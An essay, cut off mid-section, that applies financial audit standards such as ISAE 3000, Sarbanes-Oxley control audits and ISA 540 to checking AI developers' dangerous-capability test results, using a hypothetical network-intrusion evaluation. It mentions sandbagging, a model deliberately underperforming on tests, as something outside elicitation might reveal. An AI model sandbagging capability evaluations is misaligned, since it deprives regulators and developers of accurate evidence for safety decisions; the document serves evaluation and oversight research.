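# Financial audit standards as a model for auditing the quality of AI capability evaluations

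## What a financial audit promises and what a capability test can show

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human guidance. Often the developer designs the tests, runs them and writes up the result. A low result matters because the developer may rely on it to release the model with ordinary safeguards. So when a developer reports that its model cannot do a dangerous task, an outsider such as a regulator, customer or insurer has to decide whether the testing justifies the claim.

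Investors have a similar problem with company accounts. Management prepares the accounts and gains when they look good, and the people who rely on them cannot inspect the books. The usual remedy is an audit, in which an independent accountant examines the accounts and gives a written opinion on them. The accounting firm PwC told a US government inquiry that financial reporting offers "a valuable skeleton and helpful scaffolding" for holding AI companies to account. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, quotes the comment. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) responds to the common objection that AI systems are more changeable than balance sheets. He argues that the logic of an audit lies in the relation between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. PwC sells audits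 and Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits algorithms, so both have an interest in the answer. The argument is still reasonable, but whether it extends to a claim about what a model *cannot* do depends on the details of audits and tests.

A hypothetical developer gives its model fifty network-intrusion exercises, and the model completes three, a score of 6%. The developer's policy calls for stricter safeguards at 20%. The developer reports that the model cannot carry out intrusions unaided.

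### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants treat the audit of accounts as one kind of *assurance engagement*, in which an independent practitioner tests someone's claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to the people who rely on it. Audits of accounts follow the International Federation of Accountants' (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200*. The general rules for most other subjects are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and would cover an examination of AI test results. Sustainability reports move from ISAE 3000 to their own standard from December 15, 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026) is the Irish supervisor's own revision of the auditing standard.

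Every engagement has at least three parties. The *responsible party* answers for what is being examined, the *practitioner* examines it, and the *intended users* rely on the practitioner's conclusion. In the invented case, these are the developer, the outside assessor, and the regulators and customers who read the report. The IAASB notes that the responsible party often does the measuring and also hires the practitioner, as most readers would expect an AI company to do.

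IAASB also separates the *underlying subject matter* (the phenomenon being measured) from the *subject matter information* (the result of measuring it). Here, the phenomenon is the model's ability to break into networks and the result is the reported 6%. This distinction matters a great deal for AI tests, because 6% can be an accurate record of what happened in the test and still be a poor guide to what the model can do. The practitioner judges someone else's measurement in an *attestation engagement* and does the measuring in a *direct engagement*.

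*Criteria* are the benchmarks used for the measurement, such as accounting standards for financial accounts. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It defines complete criteria as ones that omit no factor that could reasonably affect the users' decisions, and reliable criteria as ones that lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Criteria for the intrusion claim would therefore have to define an intrusion and specify how hard the tester must try before a failure counts as evidence. Brown observes that AI auditors still mostly use criteria written for a single engagement, which leaves each practitioner to judge whether the criteria are any good. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the users helped choose the criteria, but in the invented case the developer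 chose the 20% line alone.

If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the practitioner may report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. For example, an assessor could give an opinion that the developer followed its published test plan, without giving an opinion on whether the model lacks the ability.

The practitioner then needs *evidence* that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (relevant and reliable). IFAC warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, running a badly configured test a thousand more times would not make up for the bad configuration.

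The last requirement is a written *conclusion*. If the practitioner cannot get the evidence, this is a *scope limitation*, and the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. If the client's proposed terms would make it impossible to give a conclusion, the practitioner should not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Some outside work on AI models would not qualify as assurance because the IAASB excludes consulting, which serves only the client, and "agreed-upon procedures", in which the practitioner carries out a list of checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. A developer that pays specialists to probe its model for two weeks and list the problems they find gets something useful, but not an opinion that a third party could rely on.

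### Reasonable and limited assurance

An engagement aims for one of two levels of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the statement is fair in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports in the negative that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is materially wrong.

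In a limited assurance engagement, IAASB allows the practitioner to examine fewer items, rely more on interviews and comparisons of trends, and do little or no testing of the company's internal checks. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner must evaluate the design of the relevant checks and confirm, by more than asking the staff, that the company put them in place. For the 6% score, limited assurance might mean reading the test plan, talking to the team and considering whether the score is plausible given those of earlier models. Reasonable assurance would require much more work, probably including tracing the published score back to the raw transcripts.

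The standards attach no percentage to either level. IAASB describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and IFAC treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgment. The idea that "reasonable assurance" means "95% confidence" comes from statistics, not the standards. Limited assurance covers an especially wide range, from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, which is why IAASB requires the report to summarise the work behind it. Researchers have proposed a longer, graded scale for AI companies. The right level depends partly on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be for users. More serious consequences call for more assurance, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. Claims that a model cannot help with mass-casualty weapons are probably among these cases.

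Reasonable assurance is less than certainty because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. IFAC therefore holds that the later discovery of a material error does not by itself show that the auditor did a bad job. Similarly, if someone got a much higher score from the model a year later, that alone would not show that the assessor who accepted the 6% figure did a bad job. Judging the assessor's work would depend on what procedures the assessor performed and what evidence those procedures produced.

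IFAC does not accept difficulty, time or cost alone as a valid reason for skipping a procedure that has no alternative. The IAASB also does not allow a practitioner who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance to relabel the engagement as limited assurance. Both rules would constrain an assessor who gets a few days with a model before its release.

### Assertions, materiality and audit procedures

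A set of accounts contains many specific claims, which auditors call *assertions*, and each can be wrong in its own way. *Existence* is the claim that whatever the accounts record is real, for example that the stock is in the warehouse. *Completeness* is the claim that the accounts leave nothing out, such as a debt. In the invented case, existence means that the fifty exercises took place and the model completed three. Completeness means that the developer has not left out runs in which the model did better.

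Auditors test these two assertions in opposite directions. For existence, they start from an entry in the ledger and look for the item it records. For completeness, they need a starting point outside the ledger, such as payments made after the year-end, which can expose bills the company failed to record. Completeness is harder to test, and IFAC concedes that an auditor cannot be certain of having received everything. To help address this, the auditor obtains a *written representation*, a signed statement from the client that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor has to weigh that statement against the other evidence rather than simply take it as proof.

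*Materiality* determines which errors matter. IFAC considers a misstatement or omission material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users. Both size and nature count. Suppose the assessor finds that the model completed four exercises, not three. The score rises to 8%, still well below the 20% threshold, so probably nobody would decide differently. A correction from 18% to 20% is the same size but would change the safeguards. If the extra success involved a fully automatic attack on a power-grid simulator, the nature of the error could make it material at any score.

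Auditors look for such errors with two broad kinds of procedure, tests of controls and substantive procedures. A *control* is a step inside the company meant to prevent or catch errors, such as having a second engineer review every score. A *test of controls* checks whether that step is well designed and whether people followed it. A *substantive procedure* checks the reported figure directly. In *reperformance*, the auditor repeats something the company did. The auditor may redo the second engineer's review to test the control, or recompute the score to check the figure.

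ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, illustrates two kinds of test using a machine-learning system that assesses credit applications and might be biased against women. For a test of detail, which is a type of substantive procedure, an assurance provider could resubmit applications with only the gender changed and see whether the decision changes. For a test of control, the provider could review the records of how the developers removed gender, and proxies for it such as first names, from the training data. ICAEW says that tests of detail alone may not be enough to establish whether a machine-learning system works correctly, and advises assurance providers to concentrate on controls in that case.

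This advice is sensible for a system that makes millions of routine decisions, but it suits a claim that a model lacks a capability less well. The developer's controls can all work, with every score reviewed and every log kept, while the test plan specifies only a weak attempt to elicit the capability. The assessor would then find an orderly process, even though the resulting score was far too low.

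### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple way to think about how checks combine. *Audit risk* is the risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It has three components, and the usual textbook version multiplies them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is how prone an assertion is to material error before anyone checks it. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the error. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too. Say the auditor assumes the worst about the first and sets it at 1.0, believes that the company's controls miss half of such errors, and plans procedures that would miss one in ten of the rest:

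1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Auditors usually solve the relation for detection risk. They cannot change inherent risk or control risk, which belong to the company, so they set the audit risk they can accept and work out how thorough their own procedures must be. If the company's controls are worthless, control risk rises to 1.0, and the auditor must lower detection risk from 0.1 to 0.05 to keep audit risk the same.

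These numbers should be treated with some caution, because IFAC permits but does not require auditors to use a mathematical model of this kind, and it regards the inputs as judgments. The 0.05 is the chance that a material error arises and nobody catches it. The chance that a clean opinion is wrong is somewhat higher. In the example, half of all cases are free of error by the time the auditor arrives, and another 5% contain an error that the auditor misses. If auditors never raise false alarms, 55% of cases receive clean opinions, and about 9% of those opinions are wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

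The multiplication is also correct only if 0.1 is the auditor's miss rate specifically for errors that got past the company. An auditor who shares the company's blind spots will miss more than that. This is the main difficulty in capability testing.

### How a developer builds a capability test

A tester can't let a model attack a real hospital network, so the tester first builds or borrows *tasks*, which are exercises that stand in for the dangerous activity. The tester then connects the model to a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A language model by itself only produces text, so the harness passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps track of earlier steps. Small choices in the harness's design can limit the score. For example, if the harness stops every run after thirty steps, the model will fail any exercise that needs forty.

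*Elicitation* means getting the model to show the most it can do. The tester may rewrite the prompts, add tools, allow more computing time, or train the model further on similar problems. The tester may also have to stop the model from refusing requests, because a model that declines every hacking request scores zero regardless of its ability. This work takes money and skilled labor, and it has no natural stopping point.

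*Scoring* turns the transcripts into a number. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing each exercise on any given attempt, and the tester allows ten attempts. The average success rate would be 10%, but the model would complete about 65% of the exercises at least once. If the *threshold*, the score at which the developer changes its conduct, is 20%, the model reaches it only by the second measure.

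An outsider who wants to interpret a low score therefore needs to know how the tester made these choices. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, from developers and outside organisations, dating from 2023 to early 2025. It graded each item of context from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). Reports did fairly well on what they evaluated (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only some reports described in detail the scaffolding, the software that supports a model during a test. Time, computing budget and access are much of what a reader needs to know to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. The grades cover disclosure, not how well the tests were run, and reporting may have improved since.

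### Why a score is a floor

Completing an exercise proves that the model can do it, unless the scorer was faulty or the answers leaked into the training data. A failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that this tester did not draw it out.

The point can be put more exactly. Write S(e) for the score the model would reach on average under elicitation method e. What matters for safety is C, the highest score that anyone could reach with the methods realistically open to them after release. The developer has tried one method, e₀, so:

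C = max S(e) ≥ S(e₀)

Each new method can raise the lower bound on C, but none can establish an upper bound, because nobody can list every method that someone might try. Experimenters have found that testers who follow their own procedure correctly can still get results well below what the model can do.

Ordinary sampling error is a separate problem and easier to handle. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a group in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. A sample can mislead, and the AUASB, the Australian auditing standards board, says auditors should worry most about concluding that no material misstatement exists when there is one. Statisticians can estimate that risk for the invented case. If the fifty exercises are a random sample of similar ones, three successes are consistent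 with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 17%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. That whole range is below the 20% line, so chance alone does not overturn the developer's conclusion. More exercises would narrow the range.

They would narrow it around S(e₀), though. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the model does with this harness and these prompts, but no information about what it would do with a better harness. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for a reason unrelated to sampling, such as an unsuitable procedure. Sampling itself is also unsettled for AI, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Brown lists the number of runs needed for a sufficient sample as an open question.

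An auditor looking for unrecorded debts can check supplier and bank records, which exist whether or not the company wrote anything down. There are no such records of a model's unused abilities. Without methods that could identify an ability from the model's internal workings, evaluators have to look for it by trying to get the model to use it.

### Three kinds of outside work

An outsider who doubts the 6% can do three different things, and people tend to call all of them "auditing".

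| Outside work | What the outsider does | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process inspection | Reads the test plan, logs and review records; interviews staff | Skipped steps, missing runs, scoring that departs from the plan, a plan that looks weak on paper | How much higher a better plan would have scored |
| Reperformance | Reruns the developer's test with the developer's own harness and settings | Broken tools, calculation errors, results that do not repeat, invented scores | Ability that the developer's methods fail to draw out |
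| Independent elicitation | Builds its own harness, prompts or training and tries for a higher score | Under-elicitation (a test that leaves the score below what the model could reach) and its minimum size; in some cases sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or its developer | Ability that neither party found |

Process inspection is close to what accountants do when they test controls, and reperformance carries over from financial auditing almost unchanged. Independent elicitation is less similar because the outsider produces a new measurement. This makes it closer to what the IAASB calls a direct engagement than to an attestation engagement, which is what most people mean by an audit.

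Trying to beat the developer's score also requires the most from the developer. An inspector needs documents and people's time, whereas an outsider attempting this may need a version of the model without its safeguards, permission to train it further, and a computing budget about as large as the developer's. *A new frontier*, published in November 2025 in the American accountants' institute's Journal of Accountancy, said that developers rarely grant the access needed to check their proprietary software. An outsider with limited access and a small budget who fails to beat 6% has learned very little. A well-resourced team that tries quite different methods and reaches 7% has given the developer's claim real support, although 7% is also only a lower bound on what the model can do.

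The risk model shows why the choice among the three matters so much. Suppose the error is under-elicitation, inherent risk is still 1.0, and the developer's internal review catches half of the cases. An outsider who reruns the same test on the same harness will get the same low score, so detection risk is close to 1.0 and the product stays near 0.5 however many times the outsider repeats the run. If an independent team would miss the error one time in five, the product falls to 0.1. The one in five is a guess. To measure it, researchers would have to take models of known ability, hide that ability, and count how often an outside team recovered it.

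## The Sarbanes-Oxley audit of internal controls, applied to an evaluation process

The most detailed rules for inspecting a company's process come from the United States, where Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of corporate frauds that auditors had failed to stop. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, Section 404(a) requires management to state in the annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on those controls, which they now do under a later PCAOB standard, *AS 2201*.

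The company therefore gets one opinion on whether its accounts are fair and another on whether its controls work. A company with poor controls may still publish correct accounts because its staff were careful or lucky that year, but the auditor has to report the poor controls anyway. An opinion on controls would be useful for AI evaluations too, since a low score from a sloppy process may be right, but outsiders have little reason to believe it.

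Suppose the hypothetical developer follows its fifty short exercises with a harder test. It builds a simulated company network and gives the model 200 runs, 25 in each of eight setups with different prompts and tools. In each run, the model has to get from the public website to the customer database without help. Under the developer's policy, a single complete intrusion would call for stricter safeguards, so one success would be material. All 200 runs fail. The developer reports that the model cannot complete the intrusion, and an outside auditor comes in to examine the process.

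### From the published claim down to the controls

The PCAOB has auditors work from the top down to choose which controls to test. The auditor starts with the financial statements as a whole, then looks at controls that affect the entire company, then at the individual accounts and assertions that could be materially wrong. For each account, the auditor identifies what could go wrong, then picks the controls that address it. The auditor does not need to test duplicate controls, or controls whose failure could not lead to a material error.

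In the example, the auditor would start from the sentence "the model cannot carry out the intrusion" and ask what could make it false. The auditor would first examine company-wide controls by asking whether the head of product can overrule the evaluation team, whether anyone on the board sees the results, and what happens if a bad result arrives a week before launch. The PCAOB also requires auditors to evaluate the period-end process, in which accountants adjust ledger totals and turn them into published statements. The nearest equivalent in an evaluation is the days when staff turn 200 transcripts into one sentence and decide which runs to leave out and how to count the ones that crashed.

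Below that level, the auditor might settle on five controls. A *checkpoint* here is a saved version of the model.

| What could go wrong | Control | Question about its design | Test of its operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests one checkpoint and releases a stronger one | Software compares the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files | Would it also catch a new tool added after testing? | Recompute both fingerprints |
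| The model fails because it refuses | The team trains a copy to stop refusing, then checks it on a list of requests | Do the requests resemble the real test? | Repeat the check and search the transcripts for refusals |
| A broken tool looks like a lack of ability | An engineer reads every failed run and records the cause | Can the engineer tell a broken tool from a weak model? | Reread runs without seeing the engineer's notes |
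| Runs stop too early | Each run gets at least $50 of computing | Is there evidence that more money would not help? | Compare the billing records of all 200 runs with the minimum |
| The published conclusion goes beyond the results | A reviewer from outside the team approves it before release | Can the reviewer block the release? | Inspect the date and content of the approval |

### Walkthroughs, design and operation

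Auditors often begin with a *walkthrough*. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and systems that the staff use, and question people at each important step. For the evaluation, the auditor might pick run 118, find the instruction that launched it, confirm the checkpoint and setup, open the transcript, and trace the score into the published total.

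While tracing run 118, the auditor asks the engineer what happens when the harness crashes mid-run. The engineer says that crashed runs get the label "incomplete" and that the engineer reads only runs labelled "failed". The published total counts both as failures. The auditor has found a gap in the controls, even though run 118 went smoothly. The PCAOB recommends questions that go beyond the single transaction because they help the auditor understand the other kinds of transaction that the process handles.

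The auditor then tests each control's design and operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch material errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as written. The auditor tests its operation by checking whether such people did carry it out as written.

The refusal check shows why design needs separate attention. Suppose the team gives the retrained copy 100 short questions about hacking and it answers them all. The same copy might still stop halfway through the long test because it finds what look like real customer records. The check could not have caught this problem, even though the staff followed the procedure exactly.

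The PCAOB ranks the ways to test whether a control works in practice, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The auditor could ask the engineer whether someone read the failed runs, watch the engineer read a few, inspect the notes, or reread the transcripts. The PCAOB also requires less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.

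Automated controls take less work to test each year. If a program compares the fingerprints, the auditor can test it once and later mostly confirm that nobody has changed it or the systems around it. That would help when a developer releases a new model every few months. The refusal check would need fresh work each time, since a new model may refuse in different places.

The $50 minimum is harder to audit. An auditor can check in minutes whether every run received it, but someone also has to decide whether $50 is enough. In a financial audit, the PCAOB tells the auditor to judge controls by the same recognised framework that management uses, such as the one published by COSO, a committee of accounting bodies. COSO's framework doesn't cover how much computing a fair test of a hacking model requires. The auditor would have to accept the developer's figure or defend a different one, and neither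 is much like testing a control.

### Deficiencies and material weaknesses

A *deficiency* exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or catch errors in time. A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will not be prevented or caught in time. The PCAOB also defines a *significant deficiency*, which is less severe than a material weakness but important enough that the people who oversee the company's reporting should hear about it. One material weakness is enough for an *adverse opinion*, in which the auditor states that the company's controls are not effective.

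The auditor judges a weakness by the error it could let through, whether or not one did get through. Suppose nobody at the developer reads the failed runs, and the auditor reads all 200 and finds that every tool worked. The missing review is still probably a material weakness, because a broken tool would have looked just like a lack of ability and no other control would have caught it. But if the reviewer approved the results before release and only forgot to date the form, that is an ordinary deficiency.

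Small problems can add up. The engineer might read only the runs that ended with an error message, while the harness fails to record some errors. Either fault alone might be tolerable, but together they let a broken run through. Auditors also take account of *compensating controls*, which can make a fault less serious. A developer that never compares fingerprints might rerun the whole test on the released model, which would catch a material difference. Rerunning three of the 200 attempts would probably be too crude to compensate.

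The size of the possible error also matters. The PCAOB observes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the recorded amount, whereas an understatement could be larger. Similarly, the earlier capability score of 6% can be too high by at most six percentage points but too low by as many as 94, so an auditor of low scores is always worried about understatement.

Almost any developer could fail this standard if it were applied strictly. The outcome would depend on how the auditor words the *control objective*, which is what a control is supposed to achieve. A well-run team can pass if the objective is that staff follow the published test plan, and a developer would naturally prefer this easier objective. If the objective is instead that the process catches any serious under-elicitation, the auditor would have to conclude that there is no reasonable possibility that the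 process missed a much higher score, and it is hard to see what evidence inside the company could support that conclusion.

If management restricts the scope of the work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion on the controls or withdraw, and does not allow a qualified opinion. A developer that withheld its transcripts, even for good security reasons, would get no opinion under this rule.

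### How many runs to check

When staff carry out a control many times, auditors usually test a sample. They first set a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of *deviations* (cases in which staff did not follow the control) at which they could still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB's sampling standard describes a tolerable rate of 5% or less as reasonable when the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more as reasonable in less demanding cases. It mentions a 5% to 10% risk of trusting the control too much (95% to 90% confidence).

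Only one of the five controls, the reading of failed runs, needs a sample. The fingerprint comparison, the refusal check and the reviewer's approval each happen once or a few times per release, and a computer can compare all 200 billing records with the minimum. For this control, a deviation is a failed run whose transcript the engineer skipped, or in which the engineer mistook a broken tool for a weak model.

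If the true rate of deviations is p and the auditor draws n runs at random, the chance of finding none is roughly

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true deviation rate is 5%, the probability of finding no deviations in a sample of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The probability is even lower at higher rates, so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The PCAOB's illustration uses 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%. Finding no deviations would support the conclusion that the true rate is within that limit, while finding two or more might make the risk that it exceeds the limit too high. One deviation falls between these cases. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time.

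A sample of 25 supports a much weaker conclusion. Setting (1 − p)²⁵ equal to 0.10 gives p ≈ 0.088, so a clean sample shows with 90% confidence only that the rate is below about 8.8%. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 11.3%.

The formula treats the population as very large. With only 200 runs, the auditor can calculate exactly how many bad runs a sample with none might have missed.

| Runs read, all without deviations | Confidence | Deviation rate is below about | Bad runs that could remain among the 200 | Chance of missing one particular run |
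|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 8.8% | up to 16 | 87.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | up to 8 | 70.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% | up to 4 | 50% |

The PCAOB says that auditors should ordinarily count a selected item they cannot examine as a deviation. By the same rule, an auditor who cannot find the transcript of a selected run should count that run as a deviation instead of drawing another. A developer with incomplete logs would quickly fail this test.

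### When one run decides the result

Sampling works well for faults that recur. If the developer misconfigured one of its eight setups, all 25 of that setup's runs are bad, and a random sample of 25 of the 200 runs has only about a 3% chance of missing all of them.

A random sample will probably miss a fault that occurs in only one run. Suppose a tool crashed in one run just as the model was about to reach the database, and the model would otherwise have succeeded. That run decides the result, because one success is enough to require stricter safeguards. A random sample of 25 of the 200 runs has an 87.5% chance of missing it. The auditor would have to read 190 runs to have a 95% chance of including it.

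Company accounts are less fragile in this way because most of their figures are totals. If a company has 200 invoices of $1,000 each and loses one, its reported sales are wrong by half a percent. The PCAOB also expects deviations from a control to be more common than the errors they cause in the accounts, since a payment without an approval stamp may still be proper. For both reasons, a small deviation rate is reassuring in a financial audit. But the developer's conclusion depends on the best of 200 attempts, which can change completely when one run changes.

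Complex tests always have some broken runs, and in many cases these are harmless. A model that would succeed in 2% of attempts would fail all of 200 working runs about 1.8% of the time. If ten random runs broke, it would fail all of the other 190 about 2.2% of the time, which is only slightly more often. The developer can lose a few runs and still have a good test, as long as breakage has nothing to do with how well the model was doing.

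Problems arise when the runs that would succeed are also more likely to break. Suppose the harness runs out of memory after 400 steps and a full intrusion takes 450. Only four of the 200 runs get past 400 steps. All four would have succeeded, but the engineer marks them as ordinary failures. The deviation rate is 2%, below the tolerable 5%. A random sample of 25 misses all four about 58% of the time, and a sample of 59 misses them about 24% of the time. An auditor who did find one would probably work out the cause, since the PCAOB requires auditors to consider why a deviation happened as well as how often. But the rate itself is of little use here, because four broken runs may reverse the conclusion in one case while ten may not matter in another.

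An auditor would probably reply that nobody has to rely on random samples. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats selecting specific items as a separate method from sampling, and allows it for items that are suspicious, unusual or especially prone to error. Auditors can also examine every item above a certain value. An auditor of the evaluation could read the 25 longest transcripts, or those with error messages, or those in which the model got furthest into the network. Any of these choices would have found the memory problem. This is a good reply, and an auditor who sampled only at random would be doing a poor job.

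Choosing transcripts by judgement works less well when a decisive run does not look unusual. An accountant can see from the ledger which invoices are large before opening any of them. The importance of a failed run depends on what the model would have done without the fault, which the log does not record. A run in which the model stopped after six steps because of one discouraging sentence in the prompt looks like dozens of ordinary failures. The PCAOB also does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. Twenty-five clean transcripts chosen by judgement do not justify a conclusion about the other 175, so the auditor may want a random sample as well.

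The auditor can read all 200 runs, which would take one person about five weeks at an hour per run. The PCAOB accepts a complete examination where the auditor can automate the procedure effectively, and it amended its evidence rules to cover software-assisted analysis of electronic records (PCAOB, 2024). A program could search every transcript for crashes, refusals and early stops, and leave the doubtful ones to a person. Examining every transcript removes the sampling risk but not the non-sampling risk, since a reader can still miss a fault and no transcript exists for a setup that the developer never tried.

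However well the controls work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to carry out substantive procedures for every assertion with a reasonable possibility of material error. The auditor also cannot infer that controls are effective from the absence of errors in the figures. An assessor who inspected only the developer's process would therefore be doing less than a Sarbanes-Oxley auditor does. To do as much, the assessor would also have to test the reported result directly, by reperformance or independent elicitation.

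### Internal audit at AI developers

Some of this testing could come from a company's *internal audit* unit, which examines the company's governance, risk management and controls and reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes how such a unit could operate at a company building the most advanced models. It connects the unit to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to make someone responsible for assurance over their handling of systemic risks and lets them decide how.

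The internal audit unit they describe could examine the model and its tests, surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, and the governance of release decisions. They expect audits of the model to give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also to cost the most and go out of date the fastest. They think the most flexible staffing arrangement is a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. They propose annual audits as a baseline, with repeat audits after serious incidents, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks where the systems allow them. If the company will not give its internal auditors technical access even under tight security, they think the auditors should offer only limited assurance.

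The paper includes poor capability testing among the risks it lists. Its sample risk register gives a score of 10 to an evaluation that fails to identify a material capability, and 15 to outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. Its sample plan allots 100 days to an audit of the cyber evaluation. These figures are illustrative, and the paper is a design proposal that includes no trial at a real developer.

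Two of the tests they suggest match controls in the 200-run example. The auditor would verify cryptographically that the tested model is the one the company deployed, and confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation techniques. The fingerprint check has a yes-or-no answer, but "rigorous" has no agreed meaning here, so an internal auditor would have the same difficulty as with the $50 minimum.

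The PCAOB lets an outside auditor use the work of internal auditors only if they are both sufficiently competent and sufficiently objective. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the outside auditor has to do personally. Tracing how errors could arise takes so much judgement that the outside auditor must either do it or directly supervise the people who do. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

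Objectivity is a weaker requirement than independence. An older PCAOB standard requires the outside auditor to be independent of the company, while internal auditors, who work for the company, maintain objectivity about the activity they audit. The detailed rules on relying on internal auditors may also need updating. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has told the PCAOB that these rules still refer to a professional framework the IIA has since replaced, with new standards in effect from January 2025. The IIA represents internal auditors and has an interest in outside auditors relying on them, but the dates are undisputed.

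An AI developer may struggle to find people who are both competent and objective, because the staff who know best whether a model could have done better are often the ones who built the test. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors drawn from technical or safety teams may check controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period. Under the PCAOB's approach, an outside auditor of the 200 runs could reasonably use an internal auditor's work on the fingerprints and the billing records, where the risk is low and the answer is easy to confirm. The outside auditor should personally read the failed runs and judge the refusal check.

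## Auditing an accounting estimate, applied to a disputed AI measurement

After testing a company's controls, an auditor still has to test its figures. Some of these are *accounting estimates*, amounts that have to be estimated because nobody can observe them directly. For example, a bank must report how much it expects to lose on loans that borrowers are still repaying. A company that owns a private business with no share price may have to report what it could sell the business for, known as its *fair value*. Capability scores raise a similar problem, because evaluators can't observe a capability directly either, and the score depends on the choice of method, data and assumptions.

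The main rules for auditing estimates are in ISA 540 (Revised), an international standard from 2018. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces it in full, and the AUASB has an Australian version. The IAASB is reviewing the standard, and its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) is a public survey of accounting firms, regulators, academics and others.

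### How auditors examine an estimate

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, or $100 million in total. Management assumes that 4% of borrowers will default and that the bank will recover half of each defaulted loan, so it reports an expected loss of $2.0 million.

Under ISA 540, the auditor must use at least one of three approaches. The first is to look at what happened between the year-end and the date of the audit report, such as whether more borrowers have stopped paying. The second is to test how management made the estimate. The third is to develop an independent estimate, as a single figure or a range.

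To test management's work, the auditor examines the method, the data and the assumptions separately. Here, the auditor would check the multiplication, compare the loan records with signed contracts, and ask why management chose 4%. The AUASB also requires the auditor to consider whether important assumptions agree with those the company uses elsewhere. A bank that assumes 4% defaults in its accounts but 6% when it sets interest rates would need to explain the difference. The auditor can also use a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In this case, each extra percentage point of defaults adds $0.5 million to the loss.

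Suppose the auditor also makes an independent estimate and finds evidence for a default rate between 4.8% and 6.8%, which gives a loss of $2.4 million to $3.4 million. The auditor's range may include only amounts that the evidence supports. Management's estimate of $2.0 million is below the range, so the misstatement is $0.4 million, the distance to the nearest end. If management had reported $2.5 million, the auditor could have accepted it even if $3.0 million seemed more likely.

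The auditor must also review how earlier estimates turned out. If the bank expected 4% of borrowers to default last year and 5% did, the estimate may still have been reasonable, since a local factory may have closed without warning. But if the bank's estimates are too low every year, the auditor should suspect bias. Estimates can also be biased when each is defensible on its own but all fall at the end of the range that makes profits look better. The guidance AASC adopted treats such a pattern as a warning sign, not as a misstatement in itself.

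The same guidance separates two sources of imprecision. *Estimation uncertainty* remains even when the company does the work properly, because nobody knows which borrowers will lose their jobs. Imprecision that comes from applying the method improperly is a potential misstatement, which the auditor can ask management to fix.

### How auditors set materiality

A common rule of thumb treats errors below 5% of profit as immaterial. If the bank earns $10 million, the threshold is $0.5 million, so the $0.4 million error is immaterial by this rule.

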